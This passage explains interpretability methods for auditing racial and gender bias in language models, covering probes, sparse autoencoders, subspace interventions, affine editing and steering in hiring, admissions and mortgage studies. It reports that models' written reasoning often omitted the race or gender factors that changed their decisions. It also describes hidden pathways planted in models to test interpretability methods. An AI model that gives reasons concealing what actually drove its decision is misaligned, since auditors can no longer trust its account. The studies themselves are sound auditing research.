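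They then placed each of the 470 names in the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged the name's activations across them. They trained a probe on 70% of the names to predict whether most people with a given name are women, and tested it on the other 30%. The table compares a probe that used the whole activation with probes that used one number, the name's position along either the gender direction or a direction derived from random words.

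| Accuracy on names not used in training | Whole activation | Gender direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

Always guessing "female" would be right for about 54% of the names, so the probes clearly recover some information about gender, though far from perfectly. In two models, a probe using a single number did better than one using the whole activation, probably because a probe that uses thousands of numbers but has only 329 training names fits accidental features of those names.

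A name's position along the gender direction also rose with the share of people with that name who are women. The correlation was 0.68 in OLMo, 0.65 in Llama, 0.44 in Phi and 0.40 in Mistral. An and colleagues then asked each model whether the name was male or female and recorded the probability of "female". That probability correlated more strongly with the share of women in every model, at 0.78 to 0.91, so asking worked better than this internal measure for finding out which gender a model associates with a name.

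A name's measured gender depends partly on the occupation in the prompt. An and colleagues gave models prompts stating that a person with a given name had one of 28 occupations, then asked for the person's gender. The name appeared both before and after the occupation, so they could compare its activations in the two places. The activation moved towards the female end of the gender direction after a mostly female occupation such as nurse, and towards the male end after a mostly male one such as comedian. Except in OLMo, the occupation changed the models' answers less for strongly male or female names than for ambiguous ones. An auditor who measures a name's gender in a neutral sentence may therefore get a different result from one who measures it in a real application.

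### Why was the gender direction a poor bias detector?

An and colleagues also tested whether the internal measure could identify occupations for which a model was biased. They took 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations, removed names and gendered pronouns, and inserted each of the 470 names in turn. They then prompted each model to predict the person's occupation, which took about 3.55 million prompts per model.

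For each occupation, they calculated two correlations. The behavioural one relates the share of a name's bearers who are women to how often the model guesses the occupation correctly. The internal one relates the name's position along the gender direction to the probability the model gives the correct occupation. A positive correlation means the model guesses correctly more often, or gives the correct occupation a higher probability, when the name is more feminine. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B.

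| Occupation | Women's share of biographies | Behavioural correlation | Internal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 92.8% | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 90.9% | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Journalist | 49.5% | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Teacher | 60.3% | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Professor | 45.1% | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | 36.8% | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Surgeon | 14.8% | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pastor | 24.1% | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Both correlations correctly suggest that Llama favours masculine names for pastors. But an auditor who relied on the internal correlation would suspect a strong bias for professors, where the model's guesses show almost none, and would largely miss the bias for nurses. Across all 28 occupations, the two sets of correlations agreed moderately in Llama (0.61) and more closely in the other models (0.76 to 0.90).

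Some of the disagreement may come from what each correlation measures. A name can raise the probability of "professor" without changing the model's top guess. A correlation also measures how consistently two quantities change together, not how large the effect is, so a tiny but regular shift can produce a high correlation. And a model may respond to something about a name that the gender direction leaves out, such as race or age.

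### Probes for race

Race is harder to study with word pairs because "black" and "white" are also colours. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) used group labels and related words as cues instead of names. They trained probes on activations from three open models processing toxic statements about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people. The probes identified the group about 75% of the time in all three models.

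This accuracy is weak evidence of how the models process names. Many of the statements mention the group outright, so a probe could succeed by detecting words such as "asians". A keyword classifier might do as well.

To see what the probes had learned, Hu and colleagues found the vocabulary words that best matched each direction. In Llama, the Black direction matched "Black" and the Chinese character for black, while the Latino direction matched "Mundo" and "BORDER". They did the same with clinical notes that gave only a patient's language or country of origin. The words for white patients were mainly about Russia, and those for Black patients were about Haiti and the Caribbean. A direction based on such notes would probably mix race with foreign birth, so it would be a poor guide to how a model treats names like Emily and Lakisha.

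Researchers can test whether a model can infer ethnicity from names by asking it. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave six models names from Florida and North Carolina voter files and compared their answers with the race voters had reported. The best result was 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a standard method that combines surnames with neighbourhood data. A probe adds little when a model readily gives the right answer, but it is more useful when the model declines to guess or when the auditor wants to know whether the information is present while the model is assessing an application.

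### What controls does a probe need?

Each Gemma 2B activation has 2,048 entries, so a linear probe can perfectly separate up to 2,049 names into any two groups, unless the activations happen to line up in an unusual way. High accuracy on the names used for training therefore doesn't show that the activations encode race or gender.

The probe should be tested on names it has not seen, not just on new prompts. Suppose a researcher places 40 names in 100 prompts each and randomly sets aside some of the 4,000 activations for testing. Nearly every name will appear in both the training and test sets, so the probe can succeed by memorising which 20 names are Black and which 20 are white. An and colleagues avoided this by averaging each name's activations before splitting the names into training and test sets.

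A control task can show how much memorisation contributes to a probe's accuracy. The researcher gives each name a random label, keeps it the same in every prompt, and trains the probe to predict it. If the probe predicts these random labels with 98% accuracy on new prompts with the same names, 98% accuracy for race under the same conditions is no evidence that the model encodes race.

To check whether accuracy on new names might be luck, the researcher can also shuffle the race labels among the names, retrain the probe and test it on the new names. Repeating this many times shows how often a probe trained on shuffled labels does as well as the original. This check matters most when there are few names. A probe that guesses at random will classify at least nine of twelve new names correctly about 7% of the time, no matter how many prompts the researcher uses.

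Even a result that passes these tests may reflect how common the names are or how they are spelled, rather than race or gender. To check frequency, the researcher can test the probe on Black and white names that are about equally common. To check spelling, the researcher can train a second classifier on only the letters and the number of tokens in each name. This classifier would do fairly well at predicting gender because many English women's names end in "a". If the probe on activations does no better, there is no evidence that it has found anything beyond spelling. Names such as Joshua and Megan make a harder test because their endings are more typical of the other gender.

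Names suggest social class as well as race, so the probe needs a separate check for class. A researcher could train it on names such as DaQuan and Jake, then test it on names such as Jabari, which Black mothers with more education often choose. If the probe fails on the test names, it may have learned class, or a racial signal that only some Black names carry.

Building the direction from something other than names, as An and colleagues did, avoids many of these problems. A direction based on "she" and "he" cannot reflect the spelling or frequency of the names in the study, but it can still reflect other differences between the two pronouns, including that "he" is much more common.

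### What does a successful probe prove?

If a probe passes these controls, the researcher can conclude that the model encodes the group, but not that it uses this information or is biased. The researcher trained the probe separately, and the model may never combine its activations the way the probe does.

A probe can fail even when the activations contain information about race or gender. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token, or used too few names. A linear probe can also miss patterns that depend on nonlinear combinations of activation values. For example, if the group depends on whether two values have the same sign, no weighted sum of them will separate the groups reliably.

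### Can researchers find a separate feature for race?

A mean-difference vector combines everything that differs between two lists of names. Some researchers try to break activations into smaller parts, each with its own meaning. The model's neurons, the individual units of the small network in each layer, are one candidate for these parts. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

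Hu and colleagues calculated the cosine between each neuron's vector and the race directions from their probes, then examined the 20 closest matches in the last four layers. They kept those whose associated words clearly fitted the group. One neuron in Llama matched Chinese surnames such as Huang and Wang, and another matched "Jamaica" and "Jazz". This fit is not independent evidence, because the researchers selected the neurons for it. They also measured how active the neurons were on text about each group, with mixed results. Neurons for Latino cues responded most clearly to the intended group in Llama and Qwen, while those for Asian and Native American cues were less selective.

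Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations, usually with many more features than there are numbers in an activation. It calculates

**f** = ReLU(*W*₁**h** + **b**₁)

**ĥ** = *W*₂**f** + **b**₂

where **f** lists how active each feature is, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and **ĥ** is an attempt to rebuild the original activation. Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants **b**₁ and **b**₂ to make the following as small as possible:

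|**h** − **ĥ**|² + λ × (sum of the entries of **f**)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active for each token. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most.

Ideally, the name "Lakisha" would activate one feature for women's names, another for African American culture and perhaps a third for unusual spellings. An auditor could then see which features' activations differ between two lists of names, instead of having to label the whole difference "race".

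The evidence that sparse autoencoders can identify race is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ahsan and Wallace that used them to reveal racial biases in clinical settings, but Tripathy and Buckmann searched for race features in their mortgage study without success.

If an autoencoder has 16,000 features and an auditor compares each one between two lists of names at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 800 will appear to differ by chance. The auditor should select features on one set of names and test them on another. Feature labels are also uncertain, because a feature that is most active on the words "African American" may respond weakly to many other things and may not respond to names at all.

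A model may still encode race even if the autoencoder finds no feature for it. The autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, and the part it misses may include racial information. Training can also split a broad concept into many narrow features, such as one for jazz and another for the civil rights movement, none of which looks like race on its own. A linear probe on the original activations can still detect the racial information, so it is worth running one before concluding that the information is missing.

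## Does replacing or removing the internal signal change decisions?

To find out whether a model uses what it infers from a name, researchers have to edit its activations and see whether its decisions change. Nguyen and Tan did this with two small models, and Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did it with four larger ones. Both teams reduced racial gaps, but they reached different conclusions about whether an edit developed on one kind of prompt works on another.

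### A bias to experiment on

Nguyen and Tan used admissions prompts that give an applicant's name, one of 20 US universities, a grade average, and the number of clubs and strong recommendation letters, and hiring prompts that cover 40 jobs. They chose the qualifications at random and drew the names from four lists of 100, one each for white, Black, Latino and Asian applicants. They tested Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, a small Meta model. Some prompts led a model to accept everyone, reject everyone or show no bias, so the researchers looked for prompts that produced racial differences. The size of the initial bias therefore can't be used to estimate how common such biases are.

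Each set of qualifications appeared with four applicants, one of each race. The bias score is the standard deviation of the model's four answers, with "Yes" counted as 1 and "No" as 0, averaged over all sets of qualifications and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if all four applicants always get the same answer and 50 if the model always accepts two and rejects two.

Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions, accepting 62% of white applicants and 49.75% of Black applicants. Telling it not to discriminate raised the score to 19.60 and cut acceptances by 25 percentage points. When the prompt disavowed affirmative action instead, Gemma rejected every applicant.

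### How do researchers learn a race subspace?

An interchange intervention takes part of the activation from one application, the source, and puts it into another, the target. The researcher chooses a subspace, which is a set of directions among the activation's many dimensions, and replaces the target's activation **h**ₜ with

**h**ₜ′ = *P*⊥**h**ₜ + *P***h**ₛ

where **h**ₛ is the source's activation at the same layer and token, *P* keeps only what lies in the subspace, and *P*⊥ keeps everything else. Suppose that activations have three numbers and the subspace is the first of them. A target of (1, 5, 2) and a source of (4, 0, 7) then give (4, 5, 2).

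If the subspace holds only race, copying its value from Deandre's application (the source) into Scott's (the target) should make the model treat Scott's qualifications as a Black applicant's. Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find such a subspace. For each pair of applications, they ran the model on a third one with the target's qualifications and the source's name, and recorded its answer. They then adjusted the subspace, without changing the model's weights, until the interchange intervention reproduced these answers as often as possible. Because the source usually had different qualifications from the target, copying the source's decision would often have given the wrong answer.

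They trained the admissions subspace on 2,000 pairs and got the best results with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. On separate test pairs, they measured interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the intervention gave the same answer as swapping the name. They balanced the pairs so guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy reached 85% for admissions at the final token in layer 10, and 84% for hiring in layer 12. At the last token of the name it was only 66%, perhaps because names differ in length, so the same position could hold a name in one prompt and another word in the other. LLaMA's best result was 72%.

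Nothing in this training refers to race, however. The subspace only has to reproduce the effect of swapping one name for another, so it will include social class, gender or rarity if these affect the decision. The number of words in a name may also matter, since many of the Asian names have two, such as Li Wei, while the other names have one. One check would be to swap two names of the same race that the model treats differently. If the subspace carries over that difference, it contains more than race.

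### What happened when they removed the difference?

Nguyen and Tan then used the subspace to reduce the bias. In race averaging, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across applicants of all races. In race projection, they set those values to zero. As controls, they averaged the whole activation or set a random 500-dimensional subspace to zero. The table shows Gemma's admissions decisions.

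| | Bias score | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.54 | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| Race averaging | 5.75 | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
| Race projection | 2.60 | 61.25% | 63.75% | 64.50% | 62.25% |
| Averaging the whole activation | 11.94 | 56.50% | 48.00% | 52.50% | 61.25% |
| Random projection | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

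Race averaging cut the bias score by more than half, but it also reversed the gap between Black and white applicants. Black applicants had been 12.25 points behind and ended up 5.25 points ahead.

Random projection got a perfect bias score by rejecting everyone, so a bias score means little without the acceptance rate. Random projection is also a weak control for race averaging, because setting a quarter of the dimensions to zero is a much more drastic change than averaging their values. In the hiring task, projecting out the race subspace made Gemma reject everyone. A better control would average the values in a random subspace.

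It is puzzling that averaging the whole activation barely changed the racial gap, since this also averages the race subspace. The edit affects only one token at one layer, so later layers can still get the name and qualifications from earlier tokens. They may do this more when the edited activation contains nothing specific to the applicant. In any case, losing the racial information in that one activation can't by itself explain the drop from 13.54 to 5.75.

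Race averaging worked less well elsewhere. It reduced Gemma's hiring score from 8.55 to 5.31 and LLaMA's admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58. In LLaMA's hiring decisions, it made the bias worse, raising the score from 26.79 to 37.84. The acceptance rate for white applicants rose from 50% to 84.5%, while the rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to 19.75%.

### Did the subspace work on other prompts?

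Nguyen and Tan took the subspace that Gemma's admissions prompts had produced and tried it in three new settings.

| New setting | Bias score before | After race averaging | Change in acceptance rate | Score after random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4 points | 3.95 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37 points | 6.52 |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | +21 points | 23.03 |

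Only the hiring result looks like a success, and random projection did nearly as well there, with a similar change in acceptances. With the bulleted list, race averaging reduced the bias mostly by making the model reject almost everyone. The list prompt differed from the original in more than its format, which Nguyen and Tan call a seemingly innocuous change. It also gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of 1%, and told the model to "consider carefully" instead of to be very selective. Any of these differences could have caused the failure. A subspace learned from the list prompts did work on the original ones, reducing the bias score from 10.94 to 6.44 with little change in acceptances.

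When the prompts stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name, Gemma's bias reversed. It accepted only 18.75% of white applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of applicants in the other groups. Race averaging greatly reduced this bias, but averaging the whole activation reduced it about equally well (5.05), so there is little reason to attribute the reduction to the race subspace specifically.

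### Which prompts brought out a gap in larger models?

Karvonen and Marks changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology workers. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. With a simple prompt, the models showed gaps of about two percentage points or less.

The gaps grew when the researchers added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points, and the gap in Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Most of the racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found were in the same direction but much smaller.

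It isn't clear why these details matter. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's text left gaps of similar size, and text from Palantir, a software company, also produced gaps. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap in the Meta setting, but it returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even these more realistic prompts lacked a detailed job description, which a real screening system would normally have.

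### Did the models' reasoning mention race?

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for references to race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They then looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the name and pronouns, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender there either. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams because skills from a military career would transfer to the job, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because of the military background.

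Models do sometimes mention race or gender in their reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on résumés from the same dataset. They counted a bias as unstated if the model cited the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where changing it flipped the decision. They found unstated effects of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black candidates. But they excluded many other tests because the models did cite race or gender, sometimes only to dismiss it as irrelevant. Reading the reasoning can therefore reveal some demographic effects, but when a model doesn't mention an attribute, that is only weak evidence that the attribute had no effect.

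### How does affine editing remove a signal?

Karvonen and Marks used affine editing to reduce the gaps in four open-weight models. They computed a race direction and a gender direction from short decision scenarios that a language model had written for an earlier study, rather than from the résumés. At each layer, they calculated the mean-difference vector and divided each component by its standard deviation across activations, so that components that vary a lot anyway counted for less. They then scaled the result to length 1.

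Call this direction **u**, and let *b* be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The edit replaces an activation **h** with

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Suppose the averages along the race direction are 2 for one group and 6 for the other, with a midpoint of 4. An applicant at 5.5 moves down to 4, and an applicant at 1 moves up to 4. The components at right angles to the direction stay the same, so if the first number in the activation is the position along the direction, (5.5, 3) becomes (4, 3). Afterwards, every applicant is at 4, so nobody can tell an applicant's group from their position along this direction.

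An older method, directional ablation, would move everyone to 0 instead. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, who introduced affine editing, point out that zero has no special meaning here. Activations often lie far from it, so in the example ablation would put every applicant further out than either group's average. When Marshall and colleagues ablated the direction for refusing requests in one model, it produced gibberish, while affine editing left its text coherent. Their target was the average activation for prompts that the model does not refuse. Race has no such neutral group, which makes the midpoint a natural choice. (Steering by addition would move every applicant by the same amount, so the difference between the groups would remain.)

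Karvonen and Marks likewise found that ablation severely impaired the Gemma-3 models. They applied the affine edit at every token and layer, which left racial and gender gaps usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The table shows the effects on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and on the share of candidates accepted with the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
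|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the rise of 13.5 points for Gemma-3 12B. If race and gender each made a difference of 12 points and the two effects added up, raising every candidate to the level of the most favoured group would increase the average acceptance rate by only 12 points. The edit must have changed something else about how the model judged candidates. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

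The researchers also removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black, to indicate a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory to indicate a white one. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit mostly removed this gap, even though its directions came from other cues in unrelated prompts.

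Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges differ in prestige and many other ways besides their association with race. Their best evidence that the models were responding to race is that editing the race direction removed the gap. But if that direction also includes social class or prestige, the edit could have removed the gap by changing those signals instead.

### Why did one edit transfer and the other not?

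Karvonen and Marks chose synthetic prompts partly because they wanted a hard test of their own method, given that Nguyen and Tan had reported poor transfer. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell what caused their contrasting results.

One difference is that Karvonen and Marks edited models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 and 3 billion. Larger models may represent race more consistently across prompts. But size can't be the only factor, because in Nguyen and Tan's study LLaMA's subspace was less accurate than Gemma's and failed to transfer at all, even though LLaMA was slightly larger.

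How the researchers found the signal seems to matter more. Specifying 500 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions takes about a million numbers, and Nguyen and Tan fitted them to the decisions in 2,000 pairs of prompts that all used the same template. A search this flexible can pick up details of the template or of how the model reaches "Yes". Karvonen and Marks used a mean difference, which involves no search for directions that change the decision. They also used 116 templates covering decisions such as hiring and credit, so quirks of any one template would tend to average out.

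The edits also differed in location. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the final token, where the activation is closely tied to the coming answer, and later layers could still retrieve the name. Editing every token at every layer leaves the model far fewer ways to retrieve it. But an edit to a single layer can still transfer. In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) calculated one vector from 110 pairs of questions and added it at one middle layer when a classifier detected bias. This improved accuracy on a different set of bias questions in all six models tested, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters. In Llama-2 13B, accuracy rose from 34% to 53%. However, the vector represents the difference between stereotyped and neutral answers, so it may partly encode a tendency to answer "unknown".

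Finally, the researchers tested their methods under different conditions. Nguyen and Tan tested whether their subspace still worked when race was stated outright and the bias ran in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks tested new résumés, companies and colleges, but the bias always ran in the same direction. Settling the question would require applying both methods to the same models and prompts, and changing the number of dimensions and layers one at a time.

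### What else might an edit remove?

Closing a gap by removing a direction doesn't prove that the gap came from race. Suppose the first number in an activation represents race, the second represents social class, and the model's score equals the second number. The average activation is (1, 1) for white names and (−1, −1) for Black names, so white names score two points higher on average.

The mean difference points diagonally, halfway between race and class, and the midpoint between the two group averages is (0, 0). The affine edit moves both averages to that midpoint, which closes the gap even though the model never used race. If the researcher instead built the direction from Black and white names that suggest the same class, it would contain only the race coordinate. Removing it would leave the averages at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the two-point gap would remain. Comparing the two edits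 can therefore show whether the model used race or class, if the researcher can find such names.

An edit can also remove information about an applicant's qualifications. Karvonen and Marks applied affine editing to the activation at every word of the résumé, including words about jobs and degrees. If some of those activations lie partly along the race or gender direction, the model loses that part of the words' meaning. MMLU scores and average acceptance rates are poor tests for this loss, because both could stay the same while the model became worse at picking the stronger candidate. An auditor could check directly by comparing how much an extra degree or five years of experience raises the acceptance rate before and after the edit.

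### Can a learned subspace create an effect?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a different objection to interchange interventions. A search for a subspace that changes the model's answer may find one that does so through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

To see how, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 4 for white names and 0 for Black names, but no later computation reads it. The second would raise the score if it increased, but it is always 0, whatever the name. Neither number alone lets a name affect the decision. Now take the diagonal direction **v** = (1, 1)/√2. An interchange along one direction gives

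**h**ₜ′ = **h**ₜ + (**h**ₛ · **v** − **h**ₜ · **v**)**v**

With a white source at (4, 0) and a Black target at (0, 0), the result is (2, 2). The second number rises from 0 to 2, which raises the score, even though no name changes that number in an ordinary run. Swapping the whole activation would give (4, 0) and leave the score unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2, in a task where the model has to work out which of two people received something. The direction was in the small network inside a layer, where many directions have no effect on later computations. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem, which counts in Nguyen and Tan's favour. But they also show that subspaces with more dimensions can have the same problem, and a search that can use 500 dimensions has a lot of freedom to find one that does.

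Changing the name in the prompt did change Gemma's decisions, so the bias was real even if the objection holds. But the name may affect those decisions through one mechanism, while intervening on the learned subspace changes them through another. In that case, the subspace would be a poor guide to how the bias arises.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the part of a direction that later computations ignore and checking whether most of the direction's effect survives. Wu and colleagues applied this test to a tiny example network from Makelov and colleagues, in which the third of three numbers plainly carries the input to the output. When they changed the input from 1 to 5, intervening on that number gave an output of 5, but the trimmed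 direction gave only 1.8, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

They also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 produced the intended answer in only about 4% of cases, while one in the residual stream did so in 70%. They would trust a subspace only if it had high accuracy on examples not used in training. Nguyen and Tan's 85% on separate test pairs is good by this standard.

High accuracy can still mislead if the search is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports interchange accuracy above 80% in untrained models with random weights, though it used nonlinear searches, which are more flexible than Nguyen and Tan's. Repeating Nguyen and Tan's search with the target answers shuffled would show how much of their 85% comes from flexibility alone.

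*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out more generally that interventions can push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether this can mislead a search for effective interventions. They added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test, so the models behaved as before, but an unusual activation could switch them on. They then searched for a direction that would change whether the model continued a sentence about, say, a king with "he" or "she". With three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions got most of their effect through the hidden pathway. On GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers during the search cut this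 share to under 5%.

The same searches rarely went wrong in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on later neurons being active outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the most obvious directions. In that case, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task and 12% to 14% on the pronoun task looked suspicious. These suspicious successes were all at the final token, where Nguyen and Tan also made their edits, though in a different model and without that restriction.

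Liu and Chen's check caught at least 80% of wrong-route successes when hidden pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. So the evidence suggests that the problem is uncommon in unmodified models, but doesn't rule it out for any particular subspace.

Affine editing is less open to this objection because it doesn't search for directions that change the answer. In Liu and Chen's unmodified models, no more than 0.2% of successful interventions based on mean differences looked suspicious, though those interventions added a vector instead of moving activations to a midpoint. The midpoint can also be an unusual value. If Black names cluster around 2 and white names around 6, few real names lie at 4, and the model's training may have included few examples with values like that.

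## Can a model treat names equally and still be biased inside?

Karvonen and Marks started with models that favoured some names and edited their activations until the gaps closed. In their mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann did the opposite. They started with a model that treated Black and white names equally, then enlarged the difference between the names' activations until decisions changed, which they took as evidence of a hidden bias. (The paper is a preliminary draft and does not represent the Bank of England's views.)

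### Equal approvals, different activations

The audit used 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name from a list of 15 Black names and the other had a name from a list of 15 white names. Gemma-3-12B-IT approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names.

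Only 22 pairs got different decisions, and 12 of these favoured the white name. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly −0.5 to 0.75 percentage points, so a gap of even one point is unlikely for these 30 names. The difference between the scores for "approve" and "deny" did not vary significantly with race either. The model's decisions did depend on the finances, since it approved more applicants with high credit scores.

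Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they subtracted the white average from the Black average to get the mean-difference vector **d**. Its length grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses just before answering.

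Both changes may have simpler explanations. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations tend to get longer with depth. The vector was about 1% as long as a typical activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in proportion to the activations. The final drop may come from rescaling. Models like Gemma rescale the activation after the last layer, and the software library used in the study normally returns the last activation after this step. Rescaling would shrink the difference between the groups along with the rest of the activation.

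### How did steering reverse the decisions?

A difference between activations may have no effect on the answer. To find out whether this one could, Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model by replacing each activation **h** at a chosen layer with

**h**′ = **h** + *a***d**

A positive *a* pushes the activation towards the average for Black names, and a negative *a* towards the average for white names. The tests used strengths from 5 to 40 in both directions at every second layer.

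They used 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with white names and 31 with Black names.

| Name on the application | Original decision | Push towards | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Approve | Black names | Almost all, at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black | Approve | White names | Few |
| White | Deny | Black names | Few |
| Black | Deny | White names | Few |

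In early and late layers, the same procedure reversed few of the 32 approvals.

Two other models also approved Black and white applicants at similar rates. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applications with Black names, and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did not reliably reverse decisions. The researchers had restricted the models to answering "A" or "B", so even a badly disrupted model would appear to make a decision. They therefore checked the combined probability of the two letters without the restriction. In Llama, that probability fell below half at the layers where steering had an effect, a sign that the model was no longer answering the question coherently.

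### Is a push of 40 still a difference between names?

The vector is about 1% as long as a typical activation, so a strength of 40 moves the activation by about 40% of its length. No change of name does anything like this. Write **d**ᵢ for the difference that swapping the name makes in pair *i*. The average movement along the direction of **d** is

average of (**d**ᵢ · **d** / |**d**|) = **d** · **d** / |**d**| = |**d**|

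On average, a real change of name corresponds to a strength of exactly 1, while the lowest strength in the experiment was 5.

Individual names vary around this average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a mean-difference vector is shorter than the typical difference within a pair, because differences in conflicting directions cancel out. Swapping one name for another might therefore change the activation by much more than 1%, and some pairs might differ by several times the average along **d** itself. But it would be surprising if any pair differed by 40 times the average.

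An experiment on a larger model from the same family gives a rough idea of how much activations normally vary. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B with pushes of 6% and 15% of the activation's length. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary activations at the token in question had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Activations stayed within this range after a 6% push, with a similarity of 0.999 to the original, but a 15% push lowered the similarity to between 0.992 and 0.994. A 40% push at right angles to the activation would lower it to 1/√(1 + 0.4²), or about 0.93.

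Researchers who steer models to control their behaviour sometimes push this hard. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests pushes of up to 100% of the activation's length. Control requires only that the steering works and the model still writes sensibly, though *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) warns that people usually choose the strength by trial and error, and that too much degrades performance. An audit has a stricter requirement because it uses steering to learn how the model handles ordinary applications, and a push that no application could produce is weak evidence of that.

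### Did the controls push equally hard?

Tripathy and Buckmann built placebo vectors from pairs of white names and pairs of Black names to check that the effect came from race and not from differences between individual names. These vectors were much shorter than the racial vector, and steering with them reversed far fewer decisions.

The two findings are not independent. Multiplied by the same number, a shorter vector changes the model's activations less, so the placebo might have failed only because it was short. The same problem affects their cross-layer test, which added the mean-difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the late difference is a meaningful signal that the model has learned to ignore in its later layers, rather than accumulated noise, but vectors from late layers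 are also much longer, which might explain the result.

Suppose that activations at layer 24 have a length of 30,000, and that the vectors have the lengths below. (Only the 1,200 comes from the study.)

| Vector added at layer 24 | Length | Strength | Size of push | Share of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial difference from layer 24 | 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 40% |
| Racial difference from layer 46 | 1,200 | 10 | 12,000 | 40% |
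| Placebo from layer 24 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 8% |

In this example, the late vector appears four times as potent as the early one, though both need the same push to reverse the decisions. The placebo would need a strength of 200 for a fair comparison.

The remedy is to set the size of the push directly. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* does this with

**h**′ = **h** + *r* |**h**| **v**/|**v**|

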